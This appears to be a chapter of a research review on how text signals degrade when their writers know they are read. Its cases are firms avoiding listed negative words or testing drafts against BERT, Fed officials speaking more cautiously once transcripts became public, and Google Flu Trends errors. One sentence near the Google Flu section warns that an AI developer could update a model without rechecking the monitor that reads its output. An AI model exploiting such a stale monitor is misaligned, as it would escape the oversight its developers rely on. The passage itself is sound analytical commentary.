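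The estimate is relative, so annual reports as a whole could still have become more negative. Zheng and colleagues found that the share of LM negative words in the reports' main descriptive sections rose by 85% between 1997 and 2018. They suggest that companies were increasingly worried about lawsuits. Both findings can be true if heavily read companies added fewer negative words than the rest.

### Which words and which companies

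Cao and colleagues also compared how often companies used words that are on the LM list but not on Harvard's in 2004–2010 and in 2012–2016. The words whose use fell most included "restructuring", "termination", "restatement", "declined", "misstatement" and "alleged". The ten largest drops were between 0.15 and 0.35 uses per filing. The ten largest percentage drops ranged from 10% to 35%.

This part of the evidence is weaker because it has no comparison group. Some words may have become less common because companies' situations improved. Companies may have written "restructuring" less often because they were doing less of it as the financial crisis receded, and a company that has not had to correct its past accounts has little reason to write "restatement".

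The same regression gives similar results for the other lists. After 2011, companies with more machine readers used relatively fewer words about litigation and uncertainty, and fewer modal words of both kinds. For litigation words, the drop was about 0.19 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of machine downloads.

The published version of the study, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), reports that the response was stronger in companies with more to gain from it, such as those that needed outside finance, and in those with less to lose, such as those at lower risk of being sued. These differences could damage the measure more than the average fall in negative words does, for the reason given in *Muddled Information*: a low count might now mean that a company is healthy, or that it needs to raise money and has little fear of a lawsuit.

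Anecdotally, some managers also deliberately write or speak for machines. According to a 2020 *Financial Times* article that Cao and colleagues cite, Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. His firm had begun to manage a substantial part of its assets with AI and algorithmic trading.

### Other explanations for the change in wording

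The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an obvious possible cause of changes in the language of filings, can't easily explain a split that opened after 2011. The Act was already in force when the sample begins in 2004, and the two groups moved together for years afterwards.

The growing length of filings is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen that annual reports became five times as long between 2005 and 2017. If the added text contains few negative words, the share of negative words falls even if companies delete none. The Harvard placebo would rule this out only if the added text lowered both shares. But most of Harvard's "negative" words are ordinary business vocabulary, so extra accounting detail could lower the LM share and raise the Harvard share at the same time.

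Suppose a 10,000-word filing has 160 LM words and 400 Harvard words, which is close to the average. The company adds 700 words of accounting notes containing 33 Harvard words and no LM words. The LM share falls from 1.60% to 1.50%, and the Harvard share rises from 4.00% to 4.05%. These changes are about as large as those in the table, even though no manager has avoided any words.

This could account for the result only if companies with one standard deviation more machine downloads lengthened their filings by about 7% more than others after 2011. That isn't a large difference when filings are growing so fast, and the regression's listed controls don't include filing length. But length had been growing since at least 2005, and the explanation requires companies with more machine downloads to have started lengthening their filings faster just after the list came out. Deliberate avoidance explains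 the timing more naturally. A test that used the number of listed words, as well as their share, would help settle the matter.

Another concern is that machines download more filings from large, heavily traded companies, which could have had better news after 2011 in ways that the regression's controls for size and trading volume miss. But better news should also have reduced the count of Harvard's negative words, at least those that really are negative. About 30% of the LM negative words that Zheng and colleagues analysed are also on Harvard's list, so the two counts should partly move together. They diverged, which is evidence against this explanation, though not conclusive.

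### Whether the words lost information

Readers can adjust for a uniform shift in wording, so this evidence doesn't show that the count became a worse guide to companies' prospects. Evidence on whether the words still predict anything is more relevant.

*Disclosure Sentiment* (Frankel, Jennings and Lee, 2022) compared the LM dictionary with machine-learning methods, which estimate from data how much weight each word or phrase should have. It tested how well each explained stock returns around the date of an annual report. The dictionary explained returns only in the period that Loughran and McDonald had originally studied. Outside that period, the machine-learning measures still explained them. The dictionary count therefore seems to have stopped tracking returns even though the reports still contained information related to them. We would expect this if companies had avoided the listed words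 without hiding the underlying news.

There are other possible reasons. Loughran and McDonald's data ended in 2008, three years before they published the list, so some of the later data come from years when few managers could have known about the list. The original correlation was also small enough to disappear in new data by chance. Finally, a method that learns its weights from returns has an advantage over a fixed list when both are tested on returns.

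#### Words that changed their company

Zheng and colleagues looked for a change in the words themselves. For each year, they trained a separate model on annual reports, which represented every word as a list of 300 numbers based on the words that tended to appear near it. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar numbers. Averaging the numbers for the positive words gives a centre for the positive group, and the same goes for the negative words. The strength of a negative word is

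$$\text{strength} = \text{similarity to negative centre} - \text{similarity to positive centre}$$

Suppose "decline" scores 0.6 for similarity to the negative centre and 0.2 for similarity to the positive centre, giving it a strength of 0.4. If companies later put the word next to more cheerful phrases, the scores might change to 0.5 and 0.3, reducing its strength to 0.2. A simple count would treat the word the same both times.

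The share of sentences in annual reports that contain both positive and negative words roughly doubled between 1997 and 2018. Zheng and colleagues suspect that managers were surrounding bad news with good news to soften it. Counting words cannot detect this tactic, because the negative words are still there.

They then tested which words predict outcomes, using 63,508 annual reports from 9,404 companies, mainly the section where managers discuss results and prospects. For each year, they divided the LM negative words into three equal groups by strength. The table compares the whole list with the strongest third. The figures are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of such words.

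| Outcome | Whole negative list | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|
| Stock return over the four days from filing, relative to the market | No significant relationship | 0.16 percentage points lower |
| Next year's earnings | Significantly lower | Lower by 5.3% of a standard deviation |
| Fraudulent accounts in the next year | No significant relationship | Odds 20% higher |

The middle and weakest thirds did not significantly predict returns or fraud, and were not strongly associated with future earnings. A fund that counts all the listed words therefore adds a lot of noise to its measure. But the whole list still predicted next year's earnings. It probably still contained some information about companies' prospects, even though its relationship with returns had faded, because earnings are a more independent check than the returns just after filing.

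Zheng and colleagues also repeated the test on returns using the full text of annual reports. With data up to 2008, both the whole list and its strongest third had a significant relationship with returns. With data up to 2018, the relationship for the whole list was much weaker and no longer significant. The relationship for the strongest third was still significant, but only at the 10% level, a lenient standard.

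These results are consistent with managers' word choices having made the words less predictive, but they don't establish it. The main test compares strong words with weak ones, and some of the weak ones may never have predicted anything. Showing that weakening caused the loss would require following the same words over time and finding that each stopped predicting as its strength fell. The fraud result also depends on only 188 cases from 119 companies, so it could easily change with more data.

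#### What weakened the words

Besides the change after the Sarbanes-Oxley rules arrived in 2002, Zheng and colleagues found a similar one after the LM dictionary came out in 2011. But they tested the two changes separately, and the words were losing strength gradually over the whole period. When a decline is gradual, almost any year will divide a stronger period from a weaker one, so we can't tell from these tests how much of the weakening came from the rules and how much from the dictionary.

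The legal explanation plausibly accounts for much of the decline, because standard risk warnings have little to do with a company's current condition. The 85% rise in the share of negative words also supports this explanation, because managers who were only trying to lower their scores would hardly have let the share grow so much.

Negative words that were also on the Harvard list weakened more than those that were only on the LM list, which also seems to favour strategy. Zheng and colleagues reason that managers would take particular care with words that both dictionaries mark as negative. But they also expected these words to be stronger to begin with, and if so, the words had more strength to lose.

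### Evidence that the wording still predicts

Zeng found that funds kept trading on the LM lists, which they should have stopped doing if gaming had made the lists useless. The SEC's usable download logs end in June 2017, so Zeng took the funds that had downloaded filings by machine in earlier years and examined their trades up to mid-2022. The trades still correlated with the tone of annual reports and with the reports' use of uncertainty and modal words. However, the link with LM tone seemed weaker in the later years of the download logs than in 2011 and 2012.

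To test whether the signal works, Zeng also calculated what an investor could have earned by buying stocks of companies whose reports had favourable wording and selling short those whose reports had unfavourable wording. The calculation used only companies whose reports a fund had downloaded by machine. From 2003 to 2022, this strategy would have returned about 5.2% a year beyond what standard risk factors explain. Over roughly the last 12 of those years, the figure was 3%.

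So the wording remained useful after the list came out, though apparently less so than before. Either decoupling or competition would produce such a fall, and Zeng's calculation can't separate the two effects. The earlier profits are hypothetical, because no fund could have traded on the list before it existed. Once many funds sell the same companies with gloomy filings, prices adjust sooner and each fund earns less, even if the words are just as informative about the companies.

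Frankel and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both found that the list no longer explained returns around the filing date, which doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence on trading profits. Their studies measure the market's reaction within days, while Zeng's portfolios draw on a selected group of companies and use several lists. Investors may also be slow to absorb what is in the text, so wording could predict later returns even if the market reacts little when the report appears.

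### Prepared reports and live answers

Zheng and colleagues found that negative words became a weaker signal in annual reports, but not in managers' answers on earnings calls or in news articles. They studied 194,928 question-and-answer sessions from 2003 to 2018 and more than six million articles. The difference may arise because managers have months to polish an annual report but only seconds to answer an analyst's question, while news writers have little reason to protect the companies.

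Annual reports differ from calls in more than preparation time, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of preparation. The law requires risk warnings in annual reports, and managers don't repeat these when an analyst asks about profit margins. A fairer test would compare the prepared remarks that open a call with the answers that follow, since the same managers deliver both on the same day.

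Live answers may also contain information that a word list doesn't capture. Frankel and colleagues found that machine-learning measures explained returns around earnings calls better than the LM dictionary did. This improvement was larger than the LM dictionary's improvement over the Harvard dictionary.

Managers can also prepare how they sound on earnings calls, where investors have used software to analyse voices since about 2008. Cao and colleagues tested whether managers' voices varied with machine readership, using a program that scored how positive and how excited they sounded in 43,462 recordings from 2010 to 2016. Managers whose companies had one standard deviation more machine downloads sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive. The relationship with excitement was much weaker.

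The result barely changed after controlling for how far earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts, so good news alone probably doesn't explain why managers sounded happier. The voice evidence is still weaker than the evidence on words. There was no event like the publication of the dictionary, so the study can't show that managers changed how they spoke when the software arrived. It also has no record of which investors analysed the recordings, and uses downloads of written filings as a stand-in.

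### From word lists to language models

In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that, unlike a word list, uses word order and context. Its release gave researchers another chance to study how funds and companies respond to a new way of reading filings.

Funds that read filings by machine seem to have adopted BERT quickly. Zeng used BERT to measure the tone of managers' discussion of results in annual reports, calculated as the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones. After BERT was released, funds that had downloaded filings by machine in the previous three years began trading in line with this measure.

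Companies responded as well. Cao and colleagues used FinBERT, a version of the model trained on financial documents, to measure the share of negative sentences in the same section. After 2018, this share fell more in companies with more AI-equipped investors. Because the download logs had ended, they counted investors as AI-equipped if those investors had advertised AI-related jobs. Their second measure was the supply of people with information-technology degrees in the states where a company's investors are headquartered. A company has little influence over where its investors are based, so this measure is less likely to reflect something else about the company.

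This result is harder to explain by word substitution, because a model that reads whole sentences may well still classify "costs above revenue" as negative. Companies that lowered their BERT score may have rewritten whole passages, left out some of the bad news or had less bad news to report. The BERT comparison has no equivalent of the Harvard placebo to help distinguish these cases.

Google published BERT, so a company can also use it to test a draft before filing. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of investor-relations departments testing drafts with algorithms. A company that does this is in much the same position as the Contestant in *Strategic Classification*, who knows the rule and can try out changes before submitting. It can also have a more capable language model write many versions of a difficult paragraph, then file the one another model rates most favourably. The company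 no longer needs to wait a year to see how investors respond to each report.

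## Federal Reserve meetings after the transcripts became public

Companies know that outsiders will read their annual reports, but members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, believed until October 1993 that their discussions were private and that staff erased the tapes. Staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed nearly verbatim transcripts and kept copies in the archives without the members' knowledge.

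The committee has 19 members: seven governors, who run the Federal Reserve from Washington, and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. It meets about eight times a year. All 19 members speak at the meetings, but only 12 have a vote at any one time.

The archive came to light because Henry Gonzalez, a congressman who thought the Fed was too secretive, was pressing it to publish full accounts of its meetings. Most members learned of the transcripts in a conference call on October 15, 1993. The Texas Observer (1994) reported that Fed officials were still saying on October 19 that no transcripts existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It formally adopted the same rule for new ones only in February 1995, but from November 1993 members could assume that their words would eventually become public.

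Greenspan had argued against this. He feared bland pronouncements and expected members to start settling decisions before meetings. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) quotes his prediction of one-to-one discussions, with "public meetings merely announcing already agreed-upon positions".

The transcripts from before and after the disclosure allow an unusually good comparison, because the change came from outside, surprised most of the members, and was probably not a reaction to how their debates were going. A few members had found out earlier in 1993, but Hansen and colleagues got similar and mostly larger effects when they left four of them out.

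Still, the two sets of transcripts are not perfectly comparable. According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, staff have lightly edited the speakers' words since 1994 to make them easier to follow. The Fed also began publishing a new form of minutes in 1993, and in February 1994 it first announced a decision straight after a meeting, according to Money and Banking's *FOMC Communication*. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 includes the effects of all these changes.

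### Why newcomers should react most

Traders cannot use a five-year-old transcript to guess the next interest-rate decision. Hansen and colleagues therefore expect members to respond to publication mainly because of career concerns, the wish to look expert to outsiders. These concerns could make members prepare more thoroughly because outsiders will see the results (discipline). They could also make members avoid standing out, since a member who is wrong alone looks worse than one who is wrong along with everybody else (conformity).

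Both effects should be stronger for newer members, because outsiders know less about them. Suppose outsiders' existing evidence about a newcomer's ability is worth as much as one meeting's performance, and their evidence about a veteran's is worth as much as nine. The next performance then counts for 1/2 of their opinion of the newcomer and 1/10 of their opinion of the veteran. If publication makes that performance twice as informative, the shares rise to 2/3 and 2/11. Publication therefore adds about twice as much to the newcomer's incentive to perform well as to the veteran's.

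Some members could disagree more when they have an audience. In several theoretical models, people who know how able they are exaggerate their differences with the group to look confident. Newcomers are less likely to know their own ability, so Hansen and colleagues expect them to conform. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, gave a more practical reason, which is that a young president with a career to build and a family to support tends to go easier on the governors.

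Discipline is harmless or even helpful to someone who reads the transcripts to learn what members thought, because a better-prepared speech can accurately record a better-informed opinion. Conformity is a problem because it makes what members say differ from what they think.

### Dissent in speeches and in votes

The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member objected aloud to Greenspan's interest-rate proposal. Using these records, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* that publication made members less willing to disagree. An earlier version (2004) found this for opinions on both current interest rates and the "bias", the committee's indication of which way rates might go next.

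Swank and colleagues used the same data to count dissents by voting members in the four years on either side of 1993. Each period had 32 meetings.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions voiced | 325 | 320 |
| Dissents voiced by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissents voiced by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Dissenting votes by regional presidents | 19 | 11 |

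Members objected aloud in about 15% of cases in the earlier period and 8% in the later one. They may have been hiding disagreement, or they may have disagreed less. Swank and colleagues looked for signs that policy decisions had become easier and found none. For example, the committee departed from the bias it had adopted at the previous meeting five times in the earlier period and eight times in the later one. This is some evidence that disagreement had not fallen, but a committee can face harder decisions and still agree on them more often.

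Votes were a poor guide to members' opinions both before and after the disclosure. Members who then voted for Greenspan's proposal voiced 27 of the 48 objections before the disclosure and 16 of the 27 after it, almost the same share. Publication therefore seems to have made members object less often, without changing how likely those who objected were to vote against the proposal.

### Newcomers and veterans in the same room

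Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings to separate the effect of publication from everything else that changed around 1993. They measured what each member talked about with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, so researchers don't have to write a word list first. Each topic gives every word a probability, and each speech is a mixture of topics. If "inflation" makes up 10% of the words in one topic and 1% in another, it should make up 7.3% of the words in a speech that is 70% the first topic and 30% the second.

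The model sorted the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics. Hansen and colleagues then used Meade's records to find which topics went with voiced dissent, and used those links to estimate the chance that a member with a given mixture of topics was dissenting. The measure is indirect, so a member who objected politely while discussing the same topics as everyone else would look like someone who agreed.

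"Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC" analyses the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members report on the economy, usually from material they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they discuss what to do about interest rates. Greenspan usually opened this part with his own proposal, so members had a clear position to support or oppose. Discipline should therefore be easiest to see in the first part and conformity in the second.

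After 1993, policy discussions became more like a series of speeches. The average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used 45% more numbers. Some of the drop in statements could come from transcript editing, since removing short interruptions lowers the count.

Editing that affects everybody equally cannot explain a difference between newcomers and veterans. The main regression is

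$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta\,E_{it} + \varphi\,(T_t \times E_{it}) + \text{error}$$

where y is a measure of how member i spoke at meeting t, E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and T is 1 after the disclosure and 0 before it. The term α allows for each person's usual way of speaking, and δ for anything that affected the whole meeting, such as a recession. The coefficient φ shows whether experience made more difference once members knew about the transcripts.

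The table gives the estimated effect of publication on a newcomer compared with a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the disclosure.

| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

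Relative to veterans, newcomers also covered a wider range of topics than before in the economic discussion and a narrower range in the policy discussion. This matches the theory's prediction that newcomers would prepare more but take less part in the debate.

The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on participation. The 3.5% effect is small, and in a 70-topic version of the model it is similar in size but not statistically significant. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's record of who dissented, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. The estimated chance of dissent across the whole committee did not change significantly either. Meade and Stasavage's finding that voiced dissent fell therefore depends more on the simple comparison over time. The much larger drop in newcomers' questions is better evidence that publication made them cautious.

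The evidence for discipline has a similar weakness. Hansen and colleagues ran a placebo test that pretended the disclosure had happened in October 1990. In the economic discussion, newcomers' use of numbers appeared to rise by 47.5%, about the same as in the real test. The placebo estimate is imprecise and could easily be due to chance, but it makes the 48% in the table less convincing. The increased use of numbers in the policy discussion is stronger evidence, because the placebo estimate there was negative.

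#### Whether newcomers became more influential

If newcomers knew more but said less of what they thought, their colleagues could have learned either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring influence, with a method similar to the one Google developed for ranking web pages. A member scores highly if the topics they raise in the economic discussion come up again when colleagues, especially influential ones, discuss policy. A second version compares the policy discussion at one meeting with that at the next.

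Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans on both measures. Their influence within a meeting rose by 2% to 7%, depending on how Hansen and colleagues measured the similarity of topics. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

However, conformity could produce part of this result. A newcomer who sticks to the topics everyone is discussing will tend to match what colleagues say at the next meeting, even without giving them any new information. The version that measures influence within a single meeting is less open to this objection, because it starts from the economic discussion, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues. But the statistical evidence for that version is weaker, especially for influence on Greenspan, where only one of three measures shows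 a significant effect, and only at the 10% level.

#### Reasoned argument

Woolley and Gardner instead counted words that people use when giving reasons and drawing conclusions. After allowing for other influences, they found that publication had no effect on how often members used such words. It also had no significant effect on their computer-coded measure of disagreement. Members used more reasoning language when they disagreed more and when speaking time was more evenly shared.

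This kind of word count can miss a change in how members arrive at their arguments. A member reading out a prepared case uses "because" and "therefore" as much as one working out a reply to a colleague. One former Fed official recalled that vigorous, unscripted debate had turned into members reading from scripts, which fits the longer speeches and the drop in questions. Members could have argued as much as before while doing more of their thinking before the meeting.

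### The meeting before the meeting

Greenspan's prediction about private discussions also follows from Swank and colleagues' model. In the model, two governors and a regional president decide whether to change the interest rate. Each forms an opinion about the economy. Competent members are always right and incompetent ones are right half the time, but nobody knows who is competent. Outsiders can never tell whether the decision was correct, so they judge members by whether they agree. Competent members always agree with each other, so agreement is a sign of competence.

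Suppose half of all potential members are competent. If outsiders see all three agree, they put the chance that each is competent at 64%. If one disagrees with the other two, they put the dissenter's chance of being competent at 17% and leave the others' at 50%.

Suppose the two governors disagree. In an open debate, the president is equally likely to side with either, so a governor ends up at 50% or 17%, which averages about 33%. If the governors first meet privately and agree on a position, they end up at 64% when the president agrees with it and 50% when the president doesn't, an average of 57%. The governors can meet easily because they all work in Washington, whereas the presidents are spread across the country.

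These figures assume that outsiders suspect nothing. In the full model, outsiders allow for the private meeting, and the governors still coordinate if they care enough about their reputations. The published transcript then shows a debate between the governors' agreed position and the president's honest one, while the governors' debate with each other has relocated to the private meeting, which isn't recorded.

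Private coordination can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose two governors and a president each have an opinion on changing the rate, and two favourable opinions would justify the change. If the governors disagree, the president's opinion should decide. But if the governors have already agreed to take the same position, they can outvote the president whatever the president knows.

#### Evidence for private meetings

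Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan used to visit each governor before FOMC meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Later, Greenspan did this at a board meeting on the Monday before, which the regional presidents did not attend. Meyer described those Monday discussions as a real exchange of ideas, unlike the prepared presentations at the FOMC meeting the next day.

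Meyer's account shows that private discussions happened, but he arrived three years after the disclosure, so it doesn't show that publication caused them. The habit may be older, since a former governor named Schultz said in a book published in the 1980s that members should argue in board meetings but "close ranks in public". There were also limits on how much debate could move into private. Hansen and colleagues note that the committee largely follows a 1976 law on open government, which discourages the full committee from meeting informally but still allows conversations between two members.

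The voting and speaking records indirectly test whether private meetings in Washington replaced open debate. If they did, governors' objections should have fallen more than presidents'. In the table of dissents above, governors' voiced objections fell by 71% and presidents' by 29%. These counts are small, but a much larger data set shows the same pattern. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) collected 5,570 interest-rate recommendations that members made between 1970 and 2008. After the disclosure, governors' rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points from 29%, more than twice the fall for presidents.

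Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they excluded the governors, so private meetings can't explain everything. The newer presidents took no part in the Washington discussions but still became more cautious in the policy debate. Publication may therefore have led governors to move some of their arguments into private conversations and inexperienced presidents to keep theirs to themselves. Only the presidents' response is plainly conformity, and nobody has a record of the governors' conversations to show how much of the debate moved there.

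### Why governors stopped voting no

Federal Reserve governors almost stopped formally dissenting after 1993. Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020), in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, report that governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four after 1993. Reserve Bank presidents cast 72 in those last 20 years. The governors' share of all dissenting votes fell from more than half to about one in twenty.

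Calomiris and Mamaysky think that governors now negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The Fed published members' votes long before it published the transcripts, so dissents were already public before 1993. If publishing the transcripts caused the drop, it must have done so indirectly. For example, a governor who has already agreed on a position in private has little reason to vote against it, and one who avoids criticising the chair on the record would look odd voting against him a few minutes later.

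*Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* suggests an alternative explanation, that dissents became rare during Greenspan's chairmanship because his personal influence was growing. It also finds that whether a member dissented depended partly on the alphabetical order of voting and on how many colleagues had already dissented, which suggests that the committee tolerated only a few dissents at a time. Members may have worried that too many would weaken the Fed, or felt that they owed support to a chair who has to defend the decision in Congress.

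The governors may also have voted together because they agreed. Thornton (2021), in *The Fed Suffers From Too Much Groupthink*, blames the lack of dissent on groupthink, which would mean that they had come to share the same opinions. If so, their votes would accurately reflect what they thought.

These explanations could all be partly right, and counting votes can't separate them. Governors kept voting together after Greenspan left in 2006, so his authority can't fully explain the pattern unless the habit continued without him. Publishing transcripts doesn't guarantee unanimity either. MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (January 2026) forecast a lasting rise in dissent, depending on who succeeded Jerome Powell as chair and how political interest-rate policy became. The forecast doesn't rely on the transcript rules.

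### Disagreement that the votes leave out

The transcripts still contain a good deal of disagreement. Iaryczower and colleagues found that 22% of members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, while only 7% of formal votes were dissents. In May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed argued for tighter policy and then voted to leave rates unchanged.

Tsang and Yang (2023), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a program to detect such cases in transcripts from 1976 to 2018. The program turns each sentence into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, compares a member's sentences with the chair's, and estimates the probability that the member voted no. They call this probability hidden dissent. It is high for a member who votes yes but talks like someone about to vote no.

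The score measures how far a member was from the chair, but not in which direction. Jerry Jordan of the Cleveland Fed dissented in favour of lower rates in 1992 and of higher rates in 1994, and scored about 0.8 both times. Tsang and Yang read his speeches as a consistent complaint that the Fed's policy was not credible, which would be lost if members were simply divided into supporters of high and low rates.

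The program correctly predicted 84% of votes in transcripts it had not seen in training. Because 93% of all votes were yes, a program that always guessed yes would be right more often on an ordinary sample. The relationship between the scores and economic conditions is more useful evidence. Hidden dissent was higher when inflation was high and unemployment was low, and these conditions explained about 23% of its variation from meeting to meeting. Votes had no such relationship with the economy. *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014) had also found none outside the late 1970s and early 1980s.

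Members' interest-rate projections provide a better check for the years after publication. Since 2012, the Fed has released individual members' anonymous views of where rates should go. When these views differed more, hidden dissent in the meeting tended to be higher, and the differences explained about 12% of its variation. So the transcripts still carry some information about real disagreement two decades after the disclosure. It is harder to say whether they carry less than they used to, because no such projections exist from before 1993.

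The program can also detect only reservations that someone voiced, so it misses any that a governor raised on Monday but didn't mention on Tuesday. It may be worse at detecting governors' reservations even when they are voiced, because it was trained to detect dissent mainly from the words of people who voted no, and after 1993 these were nearly all regional presidents.

#### A more direct sign of lost information

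Calomiris and Mamaysky describe a study by Cannon (2015) that comes closest to measuring decoupling directly, because it compares members' tone with what happened to the economy. Before 1993, presidents' tone predicted economic conditions well in advance, and governors' tone matched conditions at the time. Afterwards, presidents' tone still predicted the economy, but governors sounded more positive when the economy was worse.

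This fits the other evidence that governors changed more than presidents. It is also a more independent check than counting dissents, since members can't change the economy to match what they say. But a couple of decades include few economic upswings and downturns, so a handful of unusual episodes could reverse a correlation. Governors may also have tried to sound calm in bad times for reasons unrelated to the transcripts.

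#### Better advice, less revealing speech

Committee members can make better recommendations even as the transcripts reveal less about their personal views. Iaryczower and colleagues built a statistical model of the committee in which members care both about choosing the right interest rate and about looking competent and unbiased. They estimate that publication raised the overall chance that a member recommended the right policy, mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings. For instance, a governor who usually favours low rates might recommend a rise when most experts would, to avoid seeming biased.

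This result depends on the model's assumptions about which policy was right and why members spoke as they did, and no one can observe either. If it is correct, the governor's advice has improved, but a reader can learn less from the transcript about what the governor would prefer.

Historians who want to know how members reached their opinions are therefore better off with the older meetings. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2023) used records from 1966 to 1990 to work out each participant's preferred policy and their stated reasons for it. Anyone repeating this work with later transcripts would find more data and more carefully prepared arguments, especially from newer members, but fewer questions and objections. They also could not tell whether a governor who agreed with the chair had been arguing with him the day before.

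## Text signals that failed for other reasons

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. The people searching had no reason to make an epidemic look larger or smaller, but the estimates still went badly wrong. Gaps have also opened between newspaper coverage and the stock market, between job applications and workers' ability, and between complex prose and good science. Gaming explains little or none of this, so a gap between a signal and its target doesn't prove that anyone gamed the signal.

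### Searches for flu

Google tried to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates this share from surveillance reports, but its figures typically arrive about two weeks late. Google could count searches immediately.

In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that Google's flu estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season.

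Part of the trouble came from how Google chose its search terms. Its engineers looked through 50 million terms for those that best fitted 1,152 data points. If just one unrelated term in 100,000 happened to rise and fall with flu, that would still leave 500 of them. The engineers removed some obvious ones, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter. But the first version still partly detected winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came out of season. This is a case of regressional failure, because choosing the terms with the best fit also favours terms that fit by chance.

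Google revised the model in 2009, but the revised version began to overestimate in 2011. Lazer and his co-authors think changes to the search engine are a more likely cause than bad luck in choosing terms. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms to users. In February 2012, it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough".

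Suppose 1,000 people with a cough use the search engine, and 100 of them go on to search for flu. If a suggested search leads another 100 of them to do the same, flu searches double even though nobody else has fallen ill. Consistent with this, the service's errors closely tracked searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold, which are the searches the new features would have encouraged.

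The evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 terms it used, and it made 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so outsiders can't test the effect of any one change. Google could have tested the effect of the suggestions by withholding them from a random group of users. Alarming news coverage, the usual explanation at the time, may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13 by leading healthy people to search for flu. But the errors lasted more than two years, and the model had worked during earlier flu scares.

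*The Parable of Google Flu* distinguishes "blue team" dynamics, in which a service's engineers change the service, from "red team" dynamics, in which the people whose behaviour the data record manipulate the data. It found no sign of manipulation in Google Flu Trends. Its example of manipulation is Twitter, where campaigns and companies tried to get a candidate or product trending because they knew the news media were watching.

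Even in its worst years, the service's output contained useful information. Its average error was 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a forecast from seasonal patterns and old CDC figures. Combining the two and correcting for the service's recent errors reduced the average error to 0.232, a quarter less than the forecast without search data. The correction worked because the errors were persistent, so an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next.

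Google was therefore in much the same position as a fund that must move its threshold because every company has cut its negative words by the same amount. Google also controlled the search engine that was changing the text. An AI developer also controls its models, and could repeat Google's mistake by updating a model without rechecking the monitor that reads its output.

### Newspapers and the stock market

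The Economic Policy Uncertainty index, created by the economists Baker, Bloom and Davis, is based on how often newspaper articles mention the economy, policy and uncertainty. People often compare it with the VIX, which uses stock option prices to measure how much investors expect the US stock market to move over the next 30 days. The two usually rise together, since uncertainty about taxes or trade should make share prices less stable.

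After the US presidential election of November 2016, the newspaper index and the VIX moved apart. Pastor and Veronesi (2017) report that the newspaper index reached 254 that month, its third-highest level in 32 years, and stayed above 160 for the next five months, compared with a long-run average of 110. The VIX fell from 23 shortly before the election to 9.77 in May 2017, its lowest close since 1993.

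They argue that political statements had become less informative. In their model, volatility depends on political uncertainty multiplied by the precision of political signals, or how reliably news indicates what the government will do. Investors heard plenty of political news in early 2017, but much of it contradicted earlier news. For example, the administration called China a currency manipulator and then said it wasn't one.

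Suppose investors think there is a 50% chance of a tariff that would reduce share prices by 10%. If the president's statements about tariffs are right 90% of the time, a new statement moves the probability to 90% or 10%, and share prices move by about 4%. If his statements are right only 60% of the time, the probability moves to 60% or 40%, and prices move by about 1%. Investors are equally uncertain beforehand in both cases.

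If this is correct, policy was uncertain and the newspaper index was still tracking that uncertainty, but the relationship between uncertainty and share prices had changed. Anyone who checked the index against the VIX would have wrongly concluded that the index had failed.

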